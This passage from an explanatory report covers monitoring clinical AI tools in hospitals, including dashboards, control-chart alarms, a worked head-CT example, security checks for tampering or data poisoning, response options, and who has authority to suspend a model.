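| Outputs | Flagged scans yesterday, with CUSUM total | 10 of 100, total 1.4 | Total of 6.0 | Data scientist |
| Model | Sentinel cases with unchanged scores | 12 of 12 | 1 changed score | Data scientist |
| Use | Flagged scans opened within 30 minutes | 9 of 10 | 3 late in a day | Lead radiologist |
| Accuracy | Missed bleeds last month | 20 of 180 (11%, range 7–17%) | Warning at 27, action at 46 | Lead radiologist |
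| Patient groups | Missed bleeds in patients under 40, past year | 22 of 219 (10%, range 7–15%) | Range reaches 20% | Lead radiologist |
| Security | Queries without an order or planned test | 0 of 112 | 1 | Security analyst |

A line at the top gives the overall status, the time of the latest data and the name of the person on duty. Selecting a panel opens its control chart, with the agreed response to an alarm shown underneath. The patient-groups panel has more rows for other ages, sex and scanner. A strip along the bottom marks recent changes to software, equipment and guidelines. The 112 queries in the last row are the 100 scans plus the 12 sentinel cases.

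Each metric has one owner, so that nobody assumes a colleague is dealing with an alarm. Responsibility for the model as a whole can still be shared. IHI reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional.

The "use" panel is easy to leave out, but it matters because a flag helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes a dashboard designed to track this. The monitored model identified older emergency patients at high risk of a fall and prompted doctors to refer them to a clinic with room for about five a week. One chart followed patients from the first score to the clinic visit, using the width of each band to show how many patients were at each step.

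The chart showed that some referred patients were in hospice care or already attended the clinic, so the team changed the alert's criteria to exclude them. It also showed that more patients than expected had declined the visit, so the team rewrote the information patients received. The managers checked control charts at weekly meetings to see whether referrals were close to five and adjusted the model's cut-off when they were not. The dashboard had no accuracy panel because the model predicted falls over the next six months, and its accuracy could not be measured until that period had passed.

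### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many unhelpful alarms that they stop responding properly. It affects both the people who monitor a model and the clinicians who use it. The head-CT page alone would produce few false alarms, but the hospital runs 12 models. The table assumes that each model has a similar page and the same traffic, and that radiologists normally open 5% of flagged scans late.

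| Source of false alarms | Per month, CUSUM limit 4.5 | Per month, CUSUM limit 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate CUSUM | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Late flags | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Anomalous scans | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missed bleeds | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One model | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| Twelve models | 17 | 8 |

Raising one limit halves the total number of false alarms, and a doubling in the odds of a flag takes only about half a day longer to detect. The late-flag rule then becomes their largest source, so staff should look at it next.

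Luis and colleagues argue that their charts could reduce the risk of alert fatigue because they produced few drift signals. Having few alarms is encouraging only if the charts would also detect a real failure, which they could not test in their study.

It also helps to interrupt people only when they can prevent harm by acting at once. A data feed that has stopped or a failed check on the model file justifies a call at night, while a shift in patients' ages can wait for the Monday or Thursday review. If one scanner update triggers alarms on three panels, the software should combine them into one message. Staff should record whether each alarm revealed a real problem, a known change or nothing. If ten alarms in a row from one panel reveal nothing, its alarm limit probably needs to change, unless the panel monitors something rare and dangerous, such as an altered model file.

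### Clinical and security signals on one screen

The published accounts of Control Tower, Mayo's radiology dashboards and FAMOS describe no security panel, so there is little practical experience with one. The main argument for showing security and model metrics on the same screen is that one event can affect both. For example, a program that compresses images could raise the anomaly rate and invalidate the scans' digital signatures. A data scientist who saw only the anomaly rate might suspect a new scanner, while a security analyst who saw only the invalid signatures might suspect an attack.

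The argument against showing detailed security figures on the dashboard is that they could help an attacker. A staff member who knew the alert limits could keep an attack just below them and watch the dashboard to see whether anyone had noticed. Most radiologists also have no use for a list of suspicious queries.

A reasonable compromise is to put one line about security on the main page, with the states "normal", "under investigation" and "no data", and keep the details on a page restricted to the security team. An investigation may have to stay off the main page if showing it would alert a suspected insider. Both teams should use the same timeline of software and equipment changes so they can quickly recognise a shared cause.

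### Whether dashboards help patients

The most encouraging evidence comes from surgery. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomised 40 French surgical departments and analysed 155,362 patients. Half the departments received quarterly control charts of deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications. The share of patients with a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points more in those departments than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one fewer patient harmed for every 114 treated.

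Besides receiving charts, the departments had pairs of trained staff who ran review meetings, kept a logbook and drew up improvement plans. On average, each pair held seven meetings and recorded 20 changes to care over two years. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the meetings. Departments that followed the programme most closely improved most, but this may be because they were better run.

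A second trial shows that finding more problems does not necessarily reduce infections. Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021), in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, added control charts to the usual infection monitoring at 29 community hospitals. The charts led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 from the usual methods. Many of the problems were real, since 90% of the infections staff examined after a chart alarm involved at least two lapses in recommended practice. Yet the infection rate was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that chance could explain. The French programme's training and improvement plans may explain the different results, but the trials also differed in their patients and outcomes.

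Neither trial involved AI. The Mayo, falls-clinic and FAMOS reports describe useful discoveries or show that a system can run, but none compared patients' outcomes with and without a dashboard. Luis and colleagues did not evaluate any corrective action. Naveed and colleagues reviewed sources from all industries and found none that monitored an entire production system. They also found that investigating and responding to problems still depended heavily on people.

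A hospital group could help fill this gap without a large trial by introducing the dashboard at one site at a time, in random order, much as Baker's team phased in its charts. Comparing how long faults lasted at sites with and without the dashboard would show whether it sped up repairs, although detecting an effect on patients would take far more data.

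## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding

An alarm shows that a metric has changed, but staff still have to find out why, because a broken data feed and a change in patients need different remedies. Few hospitals have a fixed procedure for this. In the qualitative study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions monitored their models with ad hoc methods, and one informatics chief recalled starting with annual checks.

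### The order of checks

A sensible order begins with quick checks that could make the later ones misleading if staff skipped them. At the head-CT hospital it would be:

1. Data feed and version. Staff match the scanner's list of scans with the model's, and look for any recent change to the model, its settings or the scanner's software.
2. Sentinel cases. They rerun these scans and compare the flags as well as the scores, because a new operating point changes only the flags. If both are unchanged, the model itself is probably not the cause.
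3. Input drift. They compare recent patients and images with the baseline, separately for each scanner.
4. Flagged cases. A radiologist counts how many of the latest flagged scans really show a bleed.
5. Access logs and file integrity. A security analyst checks who has logged in, whether the model file matches its signature and whether every query matches an order.

When reviewing flagged cases, the radiologist should also record why each wrong output was wrong. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* for a Stanford language model that identifies surgical patients who need a hospital physician to help manage their other illnesses. They reviewed 19 cases in which the model had advised against a consultation and the doctor disagreed. The model had misread the record in only two, so retraining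 could have fixed two at most. In seven cases the written criteria were incomplete, and in six the doctor had misjudged the case or filled in the form wrongly. The other four involved later complications or incomplete notes. These proportions may make the model look better than it is, because the reviewers had built the tool themselves and doctors gave feedback on only 17% of its cases.

If a second language model checks generated notes, a change in that checker can also set off an alarm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the checker rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to see whether it has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, because a fixed set can't show whether the checker suits current patients.

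If all five checks find nothing, the cause may be how people use the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists confusing interfaces, workload and insufficient training among the causes staff should consider.

### When security checks come first

Some alarms should go to the security team immediately, including a model file that fails its signature check, a query with no matching order, and a sentinel score that changes on a day with no recorded update. If a data scientist first looks for other causes, such as a change in patients' ages, an intruder could use that time to delete the logs.

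In these cases, staff should preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. Restarting a server is a natural reaction to strange behaviour, but it wipes the server's memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. Reinstalling the model overwrites the altered file, and afterwards nobody can work out what it did or which patients it affected. A safer sequence is:

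1. Hide the flags in the reading list, so that radiologists go back to their usual order. This protects patients without touching the server.
2. Disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on.
3. Copy its memory, logs, settings, model file and recent scans to storage that ordinary accounts cannot change.
4. Stop any automatic deletion of records.
5. If the hospital needs the flags back quickly, run a verified copy of the model on another server, once staff have confirmed that the incoming scans are genuine.

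Doing all this for every alarm would be excessive, as most have harmless causes. But software can automatically save the logs, settings and file hashes whenever an alarm sounds. If an attack later turns out to have caused an apparently ordinary alarm, the hospital will have a record of the system's state at the time.

### The MHRA group's staged diagnosis

Rotalinti and colleagues propose that clinicians and manufacturers investigate in a different order. They would first check whether performance has fallen, which may indicate concept drift or severe target drift. They would then look for changes in the patients or in measurement quality, to see whether covariate drift is contributing. Finally, they would review labelling practices and the definition of the outcome. The group offers this order as a way to prioritise likely causes and does not claim that it proves any of them.

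Checking performance first works for head CT because the radiologist's report usually arrives within a day. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, staff would have to wait a month for outcomes. The group's order also has no separate step for a broken feed, a new software version or an attack. A hospital that relied on this order alone might classify a routing fault as covariate drift and plan to recalibrate the model.

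A review of labels is worth adding to the hospital's five checks, because a new reporting habit can change measured accuracy even if the model and the scans stay the same.

### A flag rate of 18%

Suppose the head-CT model's flag rate rises from 10% to 18%. A single day with 18 or more flags is weak evidence of a problem, because such days occur by chance about four times a year. But the rate stays high, and the CUSUM chart reaches its limit of 6.0 on the second day. The scan lists match, nobody has recorded a software change, and the sentinel cases give the same scores and flags as before.

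The model may be flagging more scans because more patients have bleeds, or because it has become worse at recognising scans without one. Either change could produce the same flag rate:

| Per 100 scans | Usual | Bleeds more common | Specificity lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 6 | 15.3 | 6 |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 86.6% |
| True flags | 5.4 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| False flags | 4.7 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
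| All flags | 10.1 | 18 | 18 |
| PPV | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Missed bleeds | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

One day's flagged scans are usually enough to tell whether bleeds have become more common or specificity has fallen. About 14 of the 18 should show a bleed in the first case, and about five in the second. If staff treat ten or more bleeds as evidence of the first and fewer as evidence of the second, they will be wrong about 2% of the time in either case.

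But the bleed rate and the specificity may both have changed. If 10% of scans show a bleed and specificity is 90%, the flag rate is also 18%, and half the flags are correct. When the count is close to nine, staff should review two more days of flagged scans before deciding.

PPV can be high even when no more people than usual are arriving with bleeds. For example, a new routing rule might have started sending the model follow-up scans of inpatients whose bleeds the doctors already know about. Flags on those scans would be correct but useless, and counting patients instead of scans would reveal the problem.

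If the PPV is low, the next step is to sort the false flags by scanner and by time. If the hospital has three equally busy scanners and 11 of the day's 13 false flags come from one of them, that scanner is the obvious one to check first.

Tampering could also cause a burst of false flags, perhaps because someone wanted to swamp the radiologists or discredit the model. Signs of tampering include a rise in flags just after an unexplained login, flagged scans that fail their signature checks, and archived images that differ from the scanner's own copies. A lower operating point with no entry in the change log is also suspicious, although it is more likely that a vendor's engineer forgot to record the change than that an attacker made it.

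The table lists the main possible causes, including some that the early checks have already made unlikely in this example.

| Cause | What staff would find | Bleeds among 18 flagged scans | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with bleeds | Radiologists report more bleeds in new patients | About 14 | Keep the model and cut-off, add reading time |
| Follow-up scans in the feed | The same patients appear repeatedly | About 14 | Correct the routing rule |
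| Scanner update | False flags from one scanner, starting on one date | About 5 | Warn radiologists about that scanner, call the vendor |
| Wrong images sent | Unexpected series type, higher anomaly rate | 5 or fewer | Hide the flags, repair the feed |
| New model version | Sentinel scores change | Varies | Return to the previous version |
| Lower operating point | Sentinel scores unchanged, some flags different | 5 or 6 | Restore the setting, find out who changed it |
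| Tampering | Failed signatures, unexplained logins, altered copies | Often about 5 | Hide the flags, isolate the server, preserve evidence |

### The mammography update

In the breast-screening case that Rotalinti and colleagues describe, a scanner update tripled the share of women an AI system would have recalled. The researchers were testing the system on past mammograms from a Scottish screening service, so its errors affected no patients. The service used five machines of the same make and model. With a cut-off chosen for that service, the system would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the update and 24% to 39% after it.

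The timing of the jumps in recall rate showed that software updates had caused them. The rate jumped on different dates for four of the machines, and the image headers showed that each jump coincided with that machine's update. The service did not update the fifth machine during the study. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range throughout, so a sudden change in the women was an unlikely explanation.

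The settings used to take mammograms can affect radiologists as well as AI, according to research by William Lotter's team reported in AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. So if the human and AI recall rates rise together, a scanner problem is still possible.

The vendor set separate cut-offs for the two software versions, 0.27 for the old one and 0.43 for the new one. With these cut-offs, the system would have recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers that screening had detected, whereas the first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 86%. The new cut-offs corrected the sudden jump, but the system still recalled far more women than the reader did. Setting them also took time, because too few women with cancer had been screened since the update and the researchers had to supply images from 35 more.

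A hospital should expect to investigate and respond to alarms more than once. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise users to expect an unchanged model's performance to decline as patients, equipment, protocols and scanner software change.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan suspended its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong and colleagues. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision.

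A chart of the share of patients with an alert might have given earlier warning than the nurses' complaints did. Across the 24 hospitals in the study, that share rose from 9% in the week of the first case to 11% a week later, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. The number of daily alerts barely changed in the first of those weeks, from 921 to 911, because patient numbers were falling. Staff who tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later than those who also tracked the share.

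Nobody has firmly established what caused the false alerts. Digital Health Insights attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift, but Wong's team had no accuracy figures that could confirm this.

Suspending the model looks reasonable in hindsight, even without a firm diagnosis of the problem. Michigan researchers later found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019 and had rarely caught one that staff had not already noticed. Switching it off therefore did patients little harm, though the hospital may not have known that at the time. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varies between hospitals, so other hospitals could not simply copy the decision.

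### Choosing a response

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a failing model, depending on the level of risk. The cause of the failure matters just as much, because each remedy fixes only certain problems.

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | The change is small, slow or harmless | Staff use it to put off a decision |
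| New cut-off | Scores have shifted but still rank patients well | More missed cases if staff have misread the cause |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks are consistently too high or too low | Too few recent outcomes to measure the error |
| Retraining | The relationship between inputs and outcome has changed | The model learns from wrong or poisoned records |
| Rollback | A new version caused the problem | The old version may contain a known security flaw |
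| Suspension | Serious harm is likely, or tampering is possible | Patients lose the model's benefits |

Rotalinti and colleagues match the response to the speed and size of the drift. For a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system, they suggest immediate measures such as temporarily suspending the system, urgently investigating the cause or notifying the authorities. A slow, small drift in a screening system may need only closer monitoring, documentation and recalibration at the next routine maintenance.

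Changing the cut-off could be a serious mistake in the worked example, even though it would quickly bring the number of flags back to normal. If 15 patients a day now have bleeds and the hospital raises the cut-off until the model flags only ten scans a day, at least five bleeds a day will go unflagged, compared with 1.5 if it leaves the cut-off alone.

Recalibration changes the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks patients. In the earlier sepsis example, where the odds halved at every level of risk, the correction is to subtract $\ln 2$ from the log-odds:

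$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}-0.693$$

A simple correction lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 11%, which matches what the hospital observed. It would not help if the model had also become worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients.

Extra false flags alone may not justify suspending a model. At a specificity of 87%, the head-CT model flags 18% of scans, and these still include 90% of the bleeds. The hospital gets about eight more false flags a day than usual, which adds about ten minutes of work if each takes an extra 75 seconds to read. A warning in the reading list would be a proportionate response while staff look for the cause. If they find a failed signature, they should hide the flags, because they can no longer be sure that sensitivity is still 90%.

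A team can roll back a model only if the previous version has been kept. Li and Plebani recommend locking the version used for each clinical release and recording the data snapshot and software dependencies used to build it. They also advise reassessing the model's claimed performance after any retraining, new threshold or change in how data reach the model.

Retraining is the riskiest response if staff have not ruled out data poisoning. A new version trained on the same corrupted data would probably have the same fault, perhaps even if staff added thousands of recent, clean scans.

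Rolling back to an earlier version can fail if that version was also trained on corrupted data. If a vendor retrains its model every month and an attacker began corrupting the data nine months ago, every version since then is suspect. The vendor would have to go back to a version and a data snapshot from before the first suspicious change, and remove or relabel everything that came from the compromised source. It should then test the new model on cases whose labels the attacker could not have altered, because a model that repeats the attacker's labels would score well on a test set drawn from the corrupted records.

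### Stanford's monitoring plans

It is easier to agree on a response before an alarm than during one. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care plans its responses in advance. The monitoring plan for an AI system specifies which metrics to track, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do. The metrics cover the system's integrity (whether it runs without errors), its performance (whether it is still accurate) and its impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

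Two companies' summaries of Stanford's work each add an example, though they are less reliable than the hospital's own account. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare* describes a tool that identifies inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians can answer its suggestions with "Not relevant", and if the share of these answers passes a set threshold, the hospital adjusts or retires the tool. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a review of a model for arterial disease found that some measures of its use had missed their thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow around the model, and more patients then received the tests they needed.

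*Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) reports that Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, also wants to quickly identify unsuccessful uses of AI and end them. A use can be unsuccessful even if the model is accurate, because it may not benefit anyone.

Part of a similar plan for the head-CT model might look like this:

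| Metric | Review | Owner | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate CUSUM | After every scan | Data scientist | At 6.0, start the five checks the same day |
| Missed bleeds | Monthly | Lead radiologist | At 27, audit the misses; at 46, hide the flags |
| Model file's signature | Every time the model loads | Security analyst | If it fails, refuse to load and preserve evidence |
| Time from scan to reading, for bleeds | Quarterly | Oversight committee | If flags save no time, change the workflow or end use |

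Some events should trigger action without waiting for a review. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives an example plan for an AI agent that sorts patients by urgency. A clinical board reviews the agent every 14 days, but a critical failure, such as sorting a patient without any vital sign data, immediately triggers a rollback plan.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with limited resources and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. A hospital with one part-time data scientist would do better to track and review four metrics than to track 40 that nobody reviews.

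### Who may switch a model off

A hospital should settle who has the authority to act before it introduces an AI tool, according to ECRI's Marcus Schabacker. Health Data Management separates that authority into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into service. At the head-CT hospital, any radiologist could disregard a flag. The radiologist in charge of the shift and the IT specialist on call could each hide all flags at any hour, without asking a committee or the vendor. The oversight committee would decide whether to withdraw the model permanently.

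Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it, because hiding the flags for a night is easy to reverse, while restarting too early could repeat the original harm. Censinet lists three sensible conditions for reactivation: evidence that staff have fixed the cause, a successful silent run, and approval from the clinical owner. The length of the silent run depends on the fault. Two days of scans would usually show whether the flag rate had returned from 18% to 10%, but confirming that sensitivity had recovered from 75% to 90% would take about two weeks.

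Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical workflow and another who knows the technology. A separate governance team should oversee them, if possible with no members in common, because the people who run a model may be reluctant to stop it. The hospital also needs emergency plans for pausing or decommissioning tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) adds that leaders should name the person accountable for diagnosing the root cause, since the IT department, the clinicians and the vendor can otherwise each leave the task to the others.

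Contracts should specify what the hospital and the vendor must tell each other. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* is a template with space beside each metric to record how often to check it, whether the developer or the hospital is responsible, and when one should notify the other. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also recommends assigning monitoring duties explicitly when a hospital buys a system.

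After suspending the head-CT model, the hospital would need to inform several groups:

- Radiologists and emergency doctors need to know at once that the flags are unavailable and how to prioritise scans without them.
- The vendor should hear the same day, since other hospitals may have the same fault.
- The patient-safety team should look for harm. Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems have an AI specialist or governance staff review every safety report that might involve an AI tool.
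- The device regulator must receive any report that the law requires, for example after a serious injury. Rotalinti and colleagues note that data protection and AI regulators may also have an interest.
- Other hospitals can learn from a voluntary report to ECRI's network for device problems, which has begun to receive reports about AI.

The hospital must also review the patients whose scans the system processed during the failure. Its radiologists read every scan, so an ordinary fault would mostly have caused delays. Staff can find those by comparing reading times. Tampering is worse, because the radiologist may have read an altered image too. Staff would need to compare the archived scans with the scanner's own copies, have a radiologist reread any that differ, and contact the patients whose diagnosis changes.
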